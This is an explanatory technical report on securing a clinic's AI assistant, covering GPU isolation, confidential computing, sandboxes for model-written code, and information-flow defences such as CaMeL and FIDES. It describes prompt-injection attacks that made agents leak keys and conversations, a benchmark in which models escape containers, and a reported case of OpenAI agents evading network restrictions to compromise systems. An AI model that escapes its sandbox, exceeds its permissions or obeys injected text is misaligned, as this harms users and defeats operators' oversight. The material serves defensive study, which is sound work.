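One of the easier ways to break this isolation does not require a fault in the memory chips. In July 2025 Wiz described a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to the GPU. The flaw, which has a severity score of 9.0, let a malicious container take control of the host.

When a container starts, the toolkit sets up the GPU by running a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper inherited environment variables set by the container's creator, and one such variable can tell a program to load an extra library of code. An attacker could therefore put a library in a container and have the helper load it. Wiz did this with three lines in the file that defines the container.

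If a cloud company let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, the flaw would have exposed each customer's data and models to the others. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, and Nvidia fixed it in 1.17.8. Wiz concluded that a container should not be the only barrier between customers and advised adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. A separate virtual machine for each customer would have confined an intruder to one customer's data. The clinic faces the same choice when it decides where to run its assistant's Python code.

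### Confidential computing

None of these measures protects the clinic from the company that owns the machine. Confidential computing tries to provide that protection in hardware. The processor runs the clinic's software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU extends the protection beyond the CPU. The CPU encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which keeps it in a protected region of its memory.

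The clinic can check the arrangement through remote attestation before it sends any letters. The hardware signs a report that identifies the processor as genuine and gives its firmware version, its patch level, and a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. The clinic compares these with the values it expects. If they match, the clinic knows which software will receive the letters, but not whether that software is safe. For example, a valid report for vLLM 0.21 would correctly identify the software even though that version lets callers use the API without a key.

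Forough and colleagues cite a benchmark that paired the H100 with Intel's protected virtual machines and measured a modest throughput loss of 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches. Designs that avoid part of this loss by protecting only some of the calculation can be vulnerable. One widely used shortcut reused secret values, and a 2026 attack exploited the reuse to recover the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

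Even on protected hardware, response times, memory access patterns and the length of a conversation may reveal something about its contents. If the server shares a KV cache between users, one user may still be able to run a timing attack on another. None of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed tested a shared cache on protected hardware.

A customer cannot turn on confidential computing alone, so the clinic needs a cloud company that offers both the protected virtual machines and the GPU's confidential mode, and that lets customers check the reports. Customers of a hosted model also depend on the provider. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms meant to protect customers from the provider, and all ten need the provider's cooperation. Cryptographic methods that never reveal the prompt are also far too slow. One took about five minutes per token on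 a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 300-token reply would take about 25 hours.

### A physical attack on attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. They placed a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory modules and recorded the encrypted data that passed through it. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

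The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone watching the connection can see when a value repeats, and the researchers used these repeats to work out secret keys. On Intel machines they recovered the key that signs attestation reports. They could then forge reports that passed verification, even for machines with no protection. Nvidia's confidential GPUs rely on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, so the researchers could also make an unprotected AI workload look protected.

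The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. An outside hacker would rarely have both, but the cloud company does, and it is the party that confidential computing is supposed to exclude. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of what their designs protect against. The clinic can still use attestation to guard against a remote administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host. To rely on it fully, the clinic also has to trust the people who can open the server. Because a key stolen from one server can sign reports for another, the clinic also needs separate evidence that its machine is in the data centre the company claims.

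## Where code written by the model runs

The clinic's assistant also runs untrusted code on the clinic's own machine, because its Python tool runs programs that no person has read. The tool is useful because a model that predicts the digits of an average can get one wrong, while a short program computes it exactly and can also draw the chart. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a similar web application, where users type a mathematical problem in ordinary language, the model writes code to solve it, and the application runs the code and returns the result. But a user can word a request so that the model writes code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

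*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) found that injected text can lead such agents to run harmful code, so at the clinic the harmful request could also come from whoever wrote a letter. Some failures happen without an attacker, as when a model mistakenly writes a loop that never ends.

### Running the code inside the application

The simplest way to run a generated program is to pass it to Python's exec function, which runs text as code inside the application that called it. This adds almost no delay, and the program can use every library the application has, but it can also use the application's memory, files, passwords and network connections. An attacker who controls the text doesn't need a flaw in the operating system, because nothing isolates the program from the application.

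Early versions of LangChain's feature for solving math problems worked this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected and rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

Nearly three years later, the same mistake appeared in Langflow, a tool for building agents. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail*, Langflow's component for answering questions about spreadsheet files gave the model a LangChain tool that runs Python on the server. The component did this because Langflow's developers had permanently switched on an option called allow_dangerous_code, accepting the risk on behalf of every user. OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) also scores the flaw at 9.8, partly because an attacker needed no login. Version 1.8.0 fixed it.

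### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Stronger arrangements differ mainly in which kernel the generated program can reach. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and network connections. Programs use system calls to request access to them.

A program in a container sends its system calls to the host's kernel. A program that exploits a flaw in that kernel can take control of the host and every other container on it.

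gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program, and it answers most system calls itself. gVisor's introduction to its security gives the example of a program that asks for its own process number. gVisor looks the number up in its own table, and the host receives no call. A flaw in the host's kernel is therefore usually out of reach unless the attacker first finds a flaw in gVisor.

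A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, gives the program its own copy of the Linux kernel and a few simulated devices. A flaw in that kernel gives the attacker control of only that virtual machine. The attacker needs another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one server: a container product, gVisor and three that use microVMs. One test loaded pandas and NumPy, two Python libraries for data analysis, which is close to what the clinic's tool does. The container made 62 kinds of system call to the host, gVisor made 41, and the microVMs made between 8 and 25. Fewer kinds of call leave an attacker less kernel code to search for flaws, although the count does not show how many flaws that code contains.

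Published flaws support the same conclusion. In the two years to May 20, 2026, the Linux kernel received about 3,500 CVE numbers, while the engines behind the five products received 11 in total. An ordinary program can't reach every kernel flaw, but a container offers no protection against the ones it can reach. All four flaws in runc, which starts the containers in the container product, allowed some kind of escape, while none of the three in gVisor did.

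The microVM engines had three flaws that could lead to an escape, all published in 2026. Two were in Firecracker, and nobody had published a working attack that used either to run code on the host. The third, in Cloud Hypervisor, had a severity of 8.9, and attackers could build on it to take over the host, according to its advisory. The remaining engine, libkrun, had no published flaws, but its developers run no automated fuzzing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking because nobody may have looked for flaws in it.

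A product's security also depends on how it uses its engine. Daytona, the container product, starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off the usual filter on system calls, and an operator cannot restore it without changing Daytona's code. Its results are therefore worse than a carefully configured container's would be. Arrakis, one of the microVM products, had last updated its copy of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025, 15 months before the escape flaw became public. Cloud Hypervisor's developers released a fix on the day of the advisory, but an operator gets it only when the product adopts it.

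Docker is the best-known container software, and Kata Containers runs each container in its own virtual machine. The start-up times in the table below come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper that presents a competing product, Edera.

| Where the code runs | What one kernel flaw yields | Start-up time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | The whole machine, though the code has the application's data and keys without it | None | None |
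| Container | The host and all its containers | 0.57 s (Docker) | Little slowdown |
| gVisor | Usually nothing, because the program cannot reach the host's kernel directly | 0.68 s | Slower file and network access; some software fails |
| MicroVM | One virtual machine | 1.9 s (Kata), 2.4 s (Firecracker) | Needs support from the processor; heavy file and network use can be much slower |

Start-up time probably depends a lot on how the system is set up. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every job its own Firecracker virtual machine, and its designers chose Firecracker partly because it starts fast enough for that.

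### What each choice would cost the clinic

gVisor would slow the clinic's tool very little. gVisor's *Production guide* says that programs which mostly calculate run at close to full speed, while heavy use of files or the network is slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents in a healthcare company, puts the extra delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and the slowdown at 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so users would not have noticed either.

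Compatibility is a bigger problem for other kinds of work. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that gVisor can cause trouble for build tools, because some depend on fine details of system calls. A program that draws a chart is unlikely to depend on them. MicroVMs run a real Linux kernel, but the products built on them vary in what they let a user do. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five sandboxes for coding agents on 23 capabilities that a developer might want. Two products, including the paper's own, passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12.

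*Sandlock* also argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. It proposes restricting an ordinary process with the kernel's own security features, and aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds. The process still calls the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw would be as serious as it is for a container.

MicroVMs may also be slow or unavailable on the clinic's rented GPU server, which is probably a virtual machine already. The cloud company may not allow one virtual machine to run inside another, and where it does, this nesting is slow. *ParaCell* (2026) cites a measurement in which nesting more than doubled a container's start-up time, and other work in which containers inside virtual machines lost up to three quarters of their throughput on programs that use files and the network heavily. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*,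 its fastest way of intercepting system calls also runs poorly when virtual machines are nested, but gVisor has other ways.

The clinic can avoid nesting by renting a second, small virtual machine for the Python tool and running each program there inside gVisor. An attacker who broke through gVisor would then control a machine that holds neither the language model nor the document store. The tool does not need a GPU, so the generated code would also have no access to the GPU software through which a container could take over its host.

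Many agents run with much less protection. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Five ran the model's commands in Docker containers. Three ran them directly on the user's computer and relied mainly on the user to approve risky steps. Only one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, used the operating system's own restrictions on files and network access. None of the 13 used gVisor or a virtual machine by default.

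### Models that try to escape

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., March 2026) tests whether models can break out of a container. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. In each, a model gets a command line inside a container to which the researchers deliberately added a known weakness, and it succeeds if it reads a secret file on the host. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in a container's settings or the program that runs it, and six are in the kernel or the way it separates containers. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

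The model was told to escape but not which weakness to look for. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to between one and two hours at level 5. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The largest models usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve configuration mistakes, such as giving a container control of the software that starts other containers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Across all tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights, in 16%. Many attempts cost about $1.

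A low score did not always mean a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, although it is newer than GPT-5. It gave up in 92% of its failed attempts, often with a message that the task was impossible or beyond its ability, and it refused some tasks at the start. An attacker with a more persistent model would not have the problem of it giving up.

Newer models overtook these results within about two months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task, including those at levels 4 and 5, at least once in five attempts at each. It failed 14 times, which is a success rate of 84% if it made the planned 90 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed 30 to 32 times, which would be a success rate of about two thirds on the same assumption. Part of the improvement may come from the higher token limit, because these models could use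 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, and success had risen with the limit in the first round. The benchmark can no longer measure how much the strongest models are improving.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's attack had broken it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract an operator's attention and leave the agent unable to act. At the clinic, this reasoning applies only if someone investigates when the Python tool crashes.

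The tests show that a capable model will probably find a known weakness that an operator has left open. They do not show that models can break out of a container with current software and careful settings, because every task contained a planted weakness and nobody was watching for attacks. They also do not cover gVisor or deliberate escapes from virtual machines. But careful settings are hard to get right. During development, models found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login details left in the virtual machine.

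The clinic's model is probably weaker than those at the top of the benchmark, but this offers limited protection because the sender of a letter could write the escape program in advance, and the model would only have to run it. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the bare minimum and to add container restrictions inside it. Running the Python tool on a separate machine with gVisor would follow that advice.

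### What a program can do without escaping

Generated code can do a lot of harm even when its sandbox works as intended. gVisor's *Security Model* says that a sandboxed program can do most of what a program in a container can, including reading and writing the files it has been given and making network connections. Those two abilities are enough for a program to send a patient's kidney results to a stranger.

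The clinic's tool needs no network access, so the clinic can block all of it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which proposes a design for running agents but reports no measurements, recommends blocking all traffic by default and then allowing specific destinations by name, because the numerical addresses of outside services change. Looking up a name can also leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code that let hidden instructions make the agent send out secret keys in a name lookup. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that use the network, but not before running the one that caused the lookup.

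A common reason to allow some network access is that programs often download chart-drawing libraries as they need them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to communicate between separate sandboxes and get around network restrictions, and they went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The clinic can install the libraries when it builds the sandbox, without giving the running program access to a package service.

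Credentials can end up in a sandbox by accident. If the assistant's application starts the Python tool in the usual way, the tool inherits the application's environment variables, which may include the key to the inference server and the password for the document store. The application should instead start the tool with an empty environment. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, normally places an identity token in each container, and Podala Narasimha turns this off for sandboxes.

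If the clinic later wants the tool to fetch results from the laboratory's database, the clinic can keep the password outside the sandbox and let a separate program make the request. *Tracekit Box* works this way, with a controlled channel between the virtual machine and the host. Generated code can then use the password while the channel is open but cannot copy it for use elsewhere. The outside program still has to check which patient's results the code requests.

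When an operator mounts a folder, part of the host's storage becomes visible inside the sandbox. If the clinic mounted its whole document store so that the tool could find the right letter, the program could read every patient's letters, even under gVisor. The application should instead copy in only the kidney results for the current request. It should also control what comes back. *Tracekit Box* checks each changed file before copying it to the host, and *Sandlock* is designed to let the operator preview a program's changes and then keep or discard them. The clinic needs only one picture, so the application should refuse a web page, which could run scripts in the doctor's browser.

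Data can also remain after a program ends. A doctor may want to change the colours of a chart without loading the results again, so keeping the same Python session running is convenient. If the next doctor gets that session, the first patient's results are still in its memory. A harmful program could also replace the function that draws charts, and later patients' charts would show wrong values with no error message. Podala Narasimha recommends one temporary sandbox per session. The clinic could use one for each conversation about one patient and delete it afterwards.

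This delays the first chart in each conversation by the sandbox's start-up time. With gVisor that is about 0.7 seconds, a small part of the time a long reply takes. The clinic can hide most of the delay by keeping a few empty sandboxes ready.

### Unlimited memory and processor time

A program that uses up a machine's memory or processor time can stop everything else on that machine. If the Python tool shared a server with vLLM, one faulty loop could slow every doctor's answers. Podala Narasimha's example sandbox has one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. The number of processes also needs a limit, because a program can start copies of itself until the machine can run nothing more. Daytona lets operators limit a sandbox's processor time, memory and storage, but they cannot limit its number of processes without changing Daytona's code.

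In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested whether the models themselves would prevent such overuse. CIRCLE is a set of 1,260 prompts that request programs which use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty are direct requests, and the other 1,200 include an innocent reason, such as tuning a company's servers. Chua sent the prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google that could run code on the companies' own machines. GPT-4.1 then sorted the outcomes into six categories.

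| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |

In the remaining cases, the models offered a safer task, asked a question or wrote code that did not perform the requested task. o4-mini refused most often and also completed the most tasks. None of the seven models is current, so these rates are out of date.

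Chua treats a completed task as a security failure, which seems too strict. One prompt asks for a million small data objects and a report of the memory they use, which a programmer might want to know. The prompts stayed within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, about 1 to 2 GB of memory and no network access, so a completed task means only that a demanding program ran within those limits. The test does not show that anyone slowed another customer's work.

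The most useful finding for an operator is that Google's documentation gave a time limit of 30 seconds, while Chua found none in the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Customers of those three could not tell how long a runaway program would continue, or how much it might add to the bill. Chua thinks Google's limit contributed to the many Gemini programs that ran out of time. If so, the limit worked as intended in most of those cases. The clinic can choose its own limit. A chart of one patient's kidney results should take a few seconds, so the tool could stop any program after 30 seconds and tell the doctor that the chart failed.

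## Agents that misuse the access they were given

An outsider could steal patients' letters from the clinic even if its Python tool ran in a sandbox that nobody could escape. The assistant has to read letters to do its job, so the outsider could get it to use that access on their behalf, without stealing a password.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, which was in the same folder, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

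Prompt injection can put an assistant in the same position, and it gives the outsider more control, because the sender of a letter can supply a whole plan, while Hardy's user could supply only a file name. Suppose the clinic lets its assistant e-mail summaries to patients. A sender could hide instructions in a letter to find another patient's records and e-mail them to the sender. The assistant is allowed to search records and send e-mail, so each step passes a permission check, and nothing in the tool calls shows that the sender chose those steps.

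*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where text that should count only as evidence ends up choosing or approving an action. For example, the log of a failed software test may identify the broken file, but it should not determine which tool the agent uses next or mark a change as approved. Checking the format of a tool call does not prevent this, because a call can be correctly formatted no matter where its contents came from.

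### Stolen conversations and stolen keys

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, which had a memory feature that kept information about the user for later conversations. If the user asked ChatGPT about a web page or document containing hidden instructions, those instructions could make it save the attacker's text as a memory. The saved text then influenced every later conversation. It contained instructions to add an invisible image to replies and put the user's words in the image's web address. When the app fetched the image, it sent those words to the attacker's server.

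The attacker needed only one successful injection, and closing the malicious page did not stop the theft. If the app had loaded images only from approved servers, the attacker could not have used image requests to steal the conversations. If the app had kept outside text out of the memory, the attack would have ended with the conversation in which it began.

A flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code (CVE-2025-55284) allowed secret keys to leak through domain name lookups. The attack began with instructions, hidden in a code file, to read a settings file containing API keys and then run ping, a command that tests whether a machine is reachable. The agent could run ping without the programmer's approval.

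Before ping can contact a machine, the computer has to look up the numerical address for the machine's name. The internet's naming system sends this lookup to a server responsible for the name, and an attacker can own a name and run its server. If the name contains a stolen key, the attacker receives the key in the lookup, even if ping never reaches anything. Whoever approved ping presumably considered what the command is for and overlooked the lookup.

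### What failed in eleven attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses these two attacks and nine others, and lists the security principles that each one broke. One is least privilege, and another is complete mediation, which requires every request to pass through the reference monitor. Tamper resistance means that an attacker cannot alter the parts that enforce the policy. Secure information flow limits where data may go after a component has read it. The last principle, which the paper calls the human weak link, is that designers should account for people who approve the wrong thing or choose the wrong settings.

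The paper's table marks information flow as broken in all eleven cases, so the table below lists only the other principles.

| Product | What the attacker got it to do | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hide private e-mails in a link that the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent | Put its own files on a public web server | Least privilege |
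| Devin, in a separate attack | Send out passwords and keys | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT for macOS | Send out later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | Change its own settings so that it could run the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chat service | Run a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Command-line assistants | Print control codes that the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
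| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | Copy personal details from one website into another | Human weak link |
| Cursor, a code editor | Leak keys from a programmer's computer | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leak keys through a name lookup | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer | Paste a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

Least privilege failed in six cases, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link in two each. According to the paper's written discussion, least privilege also failed in the ChatGPT case, and complete mediation and tamper resistance in the Cursor case, which raises those totals to seven, four and three.

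The counts depend on how the paper applies the principles. It does not count the Claude Code case as a failure of complete mediation, presumably because the agent's check covered ping and wrongly allowed it. Fixing that requires a better rule, whereas fixing a mediation failure requires adding a missing check. The paper applies information flow broadly, even to Amp changing its own settings, although the main harm there was that the attacker could run commands.

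The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and the paper lists that blog among its affiliations. Rehberger looks for prompt injections, and most of those in the table steal data, so information flow was likely to rank first. The more useful finding for an operator may be that narrower access would have stopped or limited at least half of the attacks, since narrowing access is simpler than tracking data through an agent.

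### The case for distrusting the model

The paper argues that no amount of training makes it safe to rely on the model to enforce these principles. Its first premise is that instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nobody knows how to prove that a trained model will always keep them separate. Researchers have not agreed on how to define this separation.

Learned defences have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers resist altered pictures, but attackers kept getting past their defences. The same has happened with language models. Attackers have defeated models trained to separate instructions from data, detectors that look for hidden instructions, and the twelve defences tested by Nasr and others. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness.

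The paper concludes from these premises that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce the policy outside it. Operating systems already treat programs this way. The kernel checks each request for a file or a network connection without trying to judge whether the program is trustworthy. In an agent, the model would propose an action, and a reference monitor made of ordinary code would allow or refuse it. The monitor must also withstand hostile requests, since a manipulated model may attack it.

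The premise about learned defences generalises from past failures, and the paper presents its claim that persistent attackers will always win as a conjecture. Someone who expects models to keep improving can reasonably doubt it. The conclusion also assumes that a designer can write a rule separating permitted actions from forbidden ones. Where the designer can, the argument is strong, because the rule works whether the model is under attack, mistaken or pursuing its own aim.

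*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that acquire new tools as they work. Learning a tool adds to the actions the model can request but gives it no new permissions, and human approval cannot replace a missing permission. Amp gained access by editing a list, which an agent built this way could not do. In Zhang's own evaluation, the system completed all 33 tasks and allowed no unauthorised action.

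### Labels that travel with the data

Access control determines whether an agent may read a letter. Information-flow control also restricts what happens to the contents afterwards. It attaches a label to each piece of data, combines the labels when data is combined, and checks them before the data reaches a tool.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. If R(x) and R(y) are the readers of two documents, then the readers of anything made from both are

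R(x) ∩ R(y),

the people who may read each of them. An integrity label records whether an untrusted person could have influenced the data, and a combination is trusted only if all its parts are. Suppose Dr Ahmed and Dr Blom may read a letter, while Dr Ahmed and Dr Costa may read a laboratory result. Only Dr Ahmed may read a summary of the two. If an outsider wrote the letter, the summary is also untrusted.

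The policy is then a rule about labels. For example, the assistant may send an e-mail only if every recipient is an allowed reader and no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The system applies the rule in ordinary code, so clever wording in the letter has no effect on the rule.

A model's output is hard to label because any word of the prompt can affect any word of the answer. The only safe choice at present is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. After the assistant opens one message from outside, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks every consequential action that follows.

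Costa and colleagues measured how policy checks affect task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat system. It has 97 ordinary tasks, which researchers can combine with injected instructions. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them. Systems such as CaMeL and the group's own FIDES reduce this drop in completed tasks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

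### How CaMeL runs a plan

Debenedetti and others published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models, and adds checks on the data that passes between them (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

If a doctor asks the assistant to find the follow-up date in a hospital letter and e-mail that date to the patient, CaMeL's planning model sees the request but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the letter, extracts the date, looks up the patient's address and sends the e-mail. CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

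To extract information from the letter, the interpreter calls another model, which reads the letter but has no tools. This quarantined model returns a value, such as a date, and the interpreter stores it with a record of its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the records attached to the call's arguments and allows or refuses the call.

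Hidden text in the letter can change the date but not the steps, which the planner fixed beforehand. The policy checks are for attacks that need no new step. If the doctor had asked the assistant to use the e-mail address given in the letter, an attacker could have supplied a different one. The program would have run as planned and sent the patient's data to the wrong person. A policy can block the e-mail because the address came from an untrusted source.

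*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separated the effect of fixing the plan in advance from that of the policy checks by rerunning CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, with 16 tasks each paired with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use, so fixing the plan in advance should defeat it. Only the other 47 pairs depended on the policy checks.

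This expectation was nearly right. With the checks off, attackers succeeded in two runs that the fixed plan should have protected. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop that would carry out whatever the file said, using whichever tool it named. This made the agent a confused deputy again. With the checks on, every attack failed in the runs that finished.

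Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to pass through CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a flag to "yes" and change it to "no" unless a kidney result is high. CaMeL labels the flag only when a step changes it. If the result is high, the program skips that step, so the flag still counts as public although it now reveals the result. The program can then use the flag to decide whether to send an e-mail.

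CaMeL can also leak information through its retries. When a run fails, ordinary code outside the interpreter starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues' own system does the tracking in an interpreter whose rules they proved correct with the proof checker Lean. The proof still assumes that the operator labels each source correctly and places the checks at the right tools.

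### How FIDES hides text

CaMeL's planner has to write the program before the documents are read, whereas FIDES lets the planning model work step by step, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or send a quarantined model a question about it.

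The planner sometimes needs an answer from the quarantined model before it can choose the next step. For example, a doctor may ask the assistant to book an appointment if a letter requests one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's reply to yes or no, which the planner reads before continuing. The quarantined model extracts the date into another variable. Because a yes or no cannot carry hidden instructions, Costa and colleagues suggest that a less strict policy could allow the booking. The writer of the letter can still cause an unnecessary appointment, but cannot use the answer to give the planner other orders.

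In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without policy checks. FIDES, which hides text from the planner, allowed 21 without checks, and a simpler defence that removed unneeded tools at the start allowed 20. With the checks on, they counted no successful attacks against any design, after excluding cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged.

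### The cost in completed tasks

The closest comparison between these designs is on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which both groups of researchers used. The percentages below are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System and model | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
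| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Randori, Garby and colleagues' agent, GPT-5.2 | Always on | 75.0% |

The models, policies and numbers of runs differ, and the test has only 16 tasks. Garby and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about plus or minus 27 percentage points for CaMeL with its checks on. The pattern is clearer than the exact figures, since CaMeL completed almost 50% fewer tasks with the checks on.

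Banking is an unfavourable setting for these systems. Costa and colleagues judged that the right action depends on a document's contents in 44% of banking tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. In the office setting, the checks lowered FIDES's score only from 63.5% to 59.0%, while the ordinary agent's score fell from 75% to 37%. This may be why *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's performance loss in AgentDojo evaluations "comparatively modest".

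FIDES also failed some tasks because GPT-4o confused variable names or read data it did not need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over an ordinary agent under the same checks grew from about 8 to 16 points. Newer models may do better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. Speed is another drawback, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

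Randori recovers some of the forbidden tasks through endorsement, which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. The planner must choose the endorsements before it sees any outside data. For the two models that Garby and colleagues tested with and without endorsement, task completion was about 10 to 13 points lower without it. Randori also tries its program on a simulated bank before using the real one, so it can correct its mistakes without reading hostile text.

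The attacker succeeded in only two of Randori's 1,296 runs under attack. Both came from the same case, in which the user asked the agent to pay according to a text file and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file. CaMeL's evaluation included the same kind of failure, which its designers had excluded from the attacks they meant to stop. Labels can show that the instructions came from a file, but not whether the file's contents can be trusted.

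A strict policy would interfere little with the clinic's present tasks. The assistant can show a doctor a summary of a letter without taking any consequential action afterwards, as long as the doctor is allowed to read the letter. The policy would interfere more if doctors wanted the assistant to book appointments or order tests because a letter had requested them.

### When every output inherits every label

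An agent that keeps a memory makes the labelling problem worse. If it reads one secret document, everything it later produces may count as secret, and so may everything other agents produce from its messages. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. When every item carries every label, the labels no longer distinguish anything, and the policy blocks harmless work.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents. They generated tasks of linked tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and assumed that an agent kept every label it encountered. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that handled sensitive data or came after an agent had been exposed to it.

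Direct links between agents reduced the number of affected calls, because a message that passes through an intermediary leaves its label there. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Across the arrangements tested, groups with a larger share of the possible links tended to have fewer affected calls (rank correlation −0.96). Giving sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped.

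Direct communication creates more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 links, so five agents have 10 and twenty have 190. Even with ideal links, some labels spread to work that did not need them. The simulation contained no language model and counted calls that a policy might block, not calls that were actually blocked, so it is better evidence of the problem's general pattern than of its size.

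*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests ways to make labels more precise. A system could estimate how much each input contributed to an answer, remove an input and check whether the proposed action changes, or examine the model's internal calculations. All three are still research problems.

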